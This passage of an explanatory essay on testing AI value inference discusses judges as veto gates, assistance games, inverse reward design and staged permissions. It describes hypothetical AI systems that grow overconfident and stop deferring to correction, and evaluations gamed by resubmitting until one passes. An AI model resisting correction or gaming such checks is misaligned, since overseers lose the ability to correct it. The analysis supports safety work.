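An unreliable judge can still be worth using as a gate. Suppose one in ten inferred reward functions is dangerous, and a judge vetoes 60% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the good ones. Of those that pass, 0.04/(0.04 + 0.855), or about 4.5%, are dangerous, so the judge has more than halved the risk. This is a good argument for adding a judge as an extra check, provided that nobody is less careful at earlier stages because a judge comes later. It also works only if a veto stops the project. If the developers can keep submitting new versions, they are in the same position as those who tested 20 assistants until one passed.

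The timing of these tests also matters. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies reward functions that language models write for training simulated robots. Its method copies a partly trained robot, trains each copy briefly on a different reward function, and compares how well the copies do the task. It recommends a reward function only when the same one keeps winning by a clear margin. The researchers found that early comparisons were unreliable because a robot that can hardly do anything doesn't reach the situations where the reward functions differ.

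In one task with a robot arm and three hand-designed reward functions, training began with a reward for rough progress and later switched to one for the task itself. The average peak success rate was 39%, compared with 22% when the second reward was used from the start, although results varied a lot between runs. This comparison was possible because success at the task is easy to measure, which is rarely true of human values. But timing is probably a problem for human values too, because an assistant's mistakes in moving money between pension funds can't show up until it is able to move the money.

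### Staying uncertain and deferring

On another view, no test should ever settle whether an AI has inferred a person's values correctly. In an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction as long as it is uncertain.

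Suppose a robot estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to someone and a 20% chance of being worth −2. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If it proposes the action first and the person stops it whenever it would do harm, the expected value is 0.8, so asking first is better even though the action is probably beneficial.

This incentive disappears when the robot becomes certain. Suppose asking uses up 0.01 worth of the person's time. If the robot puts the chance of harm at one in a thousand, asking avoids an expected loss of only 0.002, so the robot acts on its own. That is sensible if the robot's estimate is accurate. But after a hundred mornings with the broken coffee machine, the drinks calculation gave a probability of more than 99.999% that the office worker preferred tea. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues more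 generally that a robot with a wrong model of the person may stop deferring. Brown and colleagues add that assistance games provide no way to check whether the robot has learned the right values.

Supporters can reply that the robot should never have been that sure. Suppose its designers had given a 5% starting probability to the hypothesis that she prefers coffee and the coffee machine is broken two mornings in three, and 95% to the hypothesis that tea is better by 1. After 75 teas and 25 coffees, the first hypothesis would still have a probability of about 5%, because both fit the record equally well. The robot would then expect to lose 0.05 by serving tea without asking, so asking would be worthwhile if it loses only 0.01. This reply works when designers think of the right alternative. When they don't, they can still limit how confident the robot may become, but that limit is a rule they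 chose in advance rather than something the robot learned about the person.

*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to a written reward function. The robot treats the function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer sets rewards for several kinds of ground without thinking of lava. A robot that takes these rewards literally may walk across lava, while one that uses inverse reward design is unsure what reward lava should have and goes round it.

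A robot that avoids everything new isn't much use, because almost everything is new in some respect. A cautious robot also has to notice that lava is different from the ground it knows. Mahmud and colleagues used a version of this lava problem in their experiments. The standard method they tested had no lava in its training data and didn't learn to avoid it.

Testers can check deference directly. It is much easier to observe whether a robot stops when someone tells it to than whether it has understood what that person wants from retirement. A robot might still stop unimportant tasks but carry on with important ones, so testers should include cases where its inferred reward function strongly favours carrying on.

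### Permission that widens with the evidence

A third approach is to let a system act alone only on the kinds of decision where people have checked it. The office worker's assistant might start by choosing her drinks. After several hundred good choices, it could order her lunch, and later pay her regular bills. It could comment on her pension long before it could move any of the money in it.

But each extension takes the assistant into a kind of case where it has no track record. Its record with drinks is weak evidence of how well it will handle bills and almost no evidence of how well it will handle pensions, especially if it has learned to predict her approval. A long run of successes may also lead people to extend its permissions faster than the evidence justifies.

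Testers can collect this evidence before the assistant has permission to pay bills. For the first few months, it could recommend which bills to pay while she makes the payments herself. This would produce the right kind of test cases without letting the assistant do much damage. Testers could add cases where a sensible-looking mistake is likely, such as a duplicate invoice or a fee on page 40. If the assistant fails, it doesn't get permission to pay bills, and perhaps loses other permissions that depended on the same inference.

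This works best for decisions that are frequent and reversible. Someone who pays 20 bills a month needs 15 months to reach 300, or less if other people's bills are included. But most people choose a pension fund or write a will only a few times in their lives. For those decisions, an assistant's first independent choice may also be the last one that matters, so it makes sense for the assistant to keep making recommendations and leave the decision to the person.

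Someone also has to decide which cases are of the same kind. A payment system handles an electricity bill and a bill for a relative's care the same way, but the second may involve guilt, a family argument or an old promise. Permission to pay "bills" covers both, even if all 300 test cases were for electricity. Testers can reduce the risk of approving untested kinds of cases by sorting cases by what the person cares about in each one, but that is partly what the assistant was supposed to infer.
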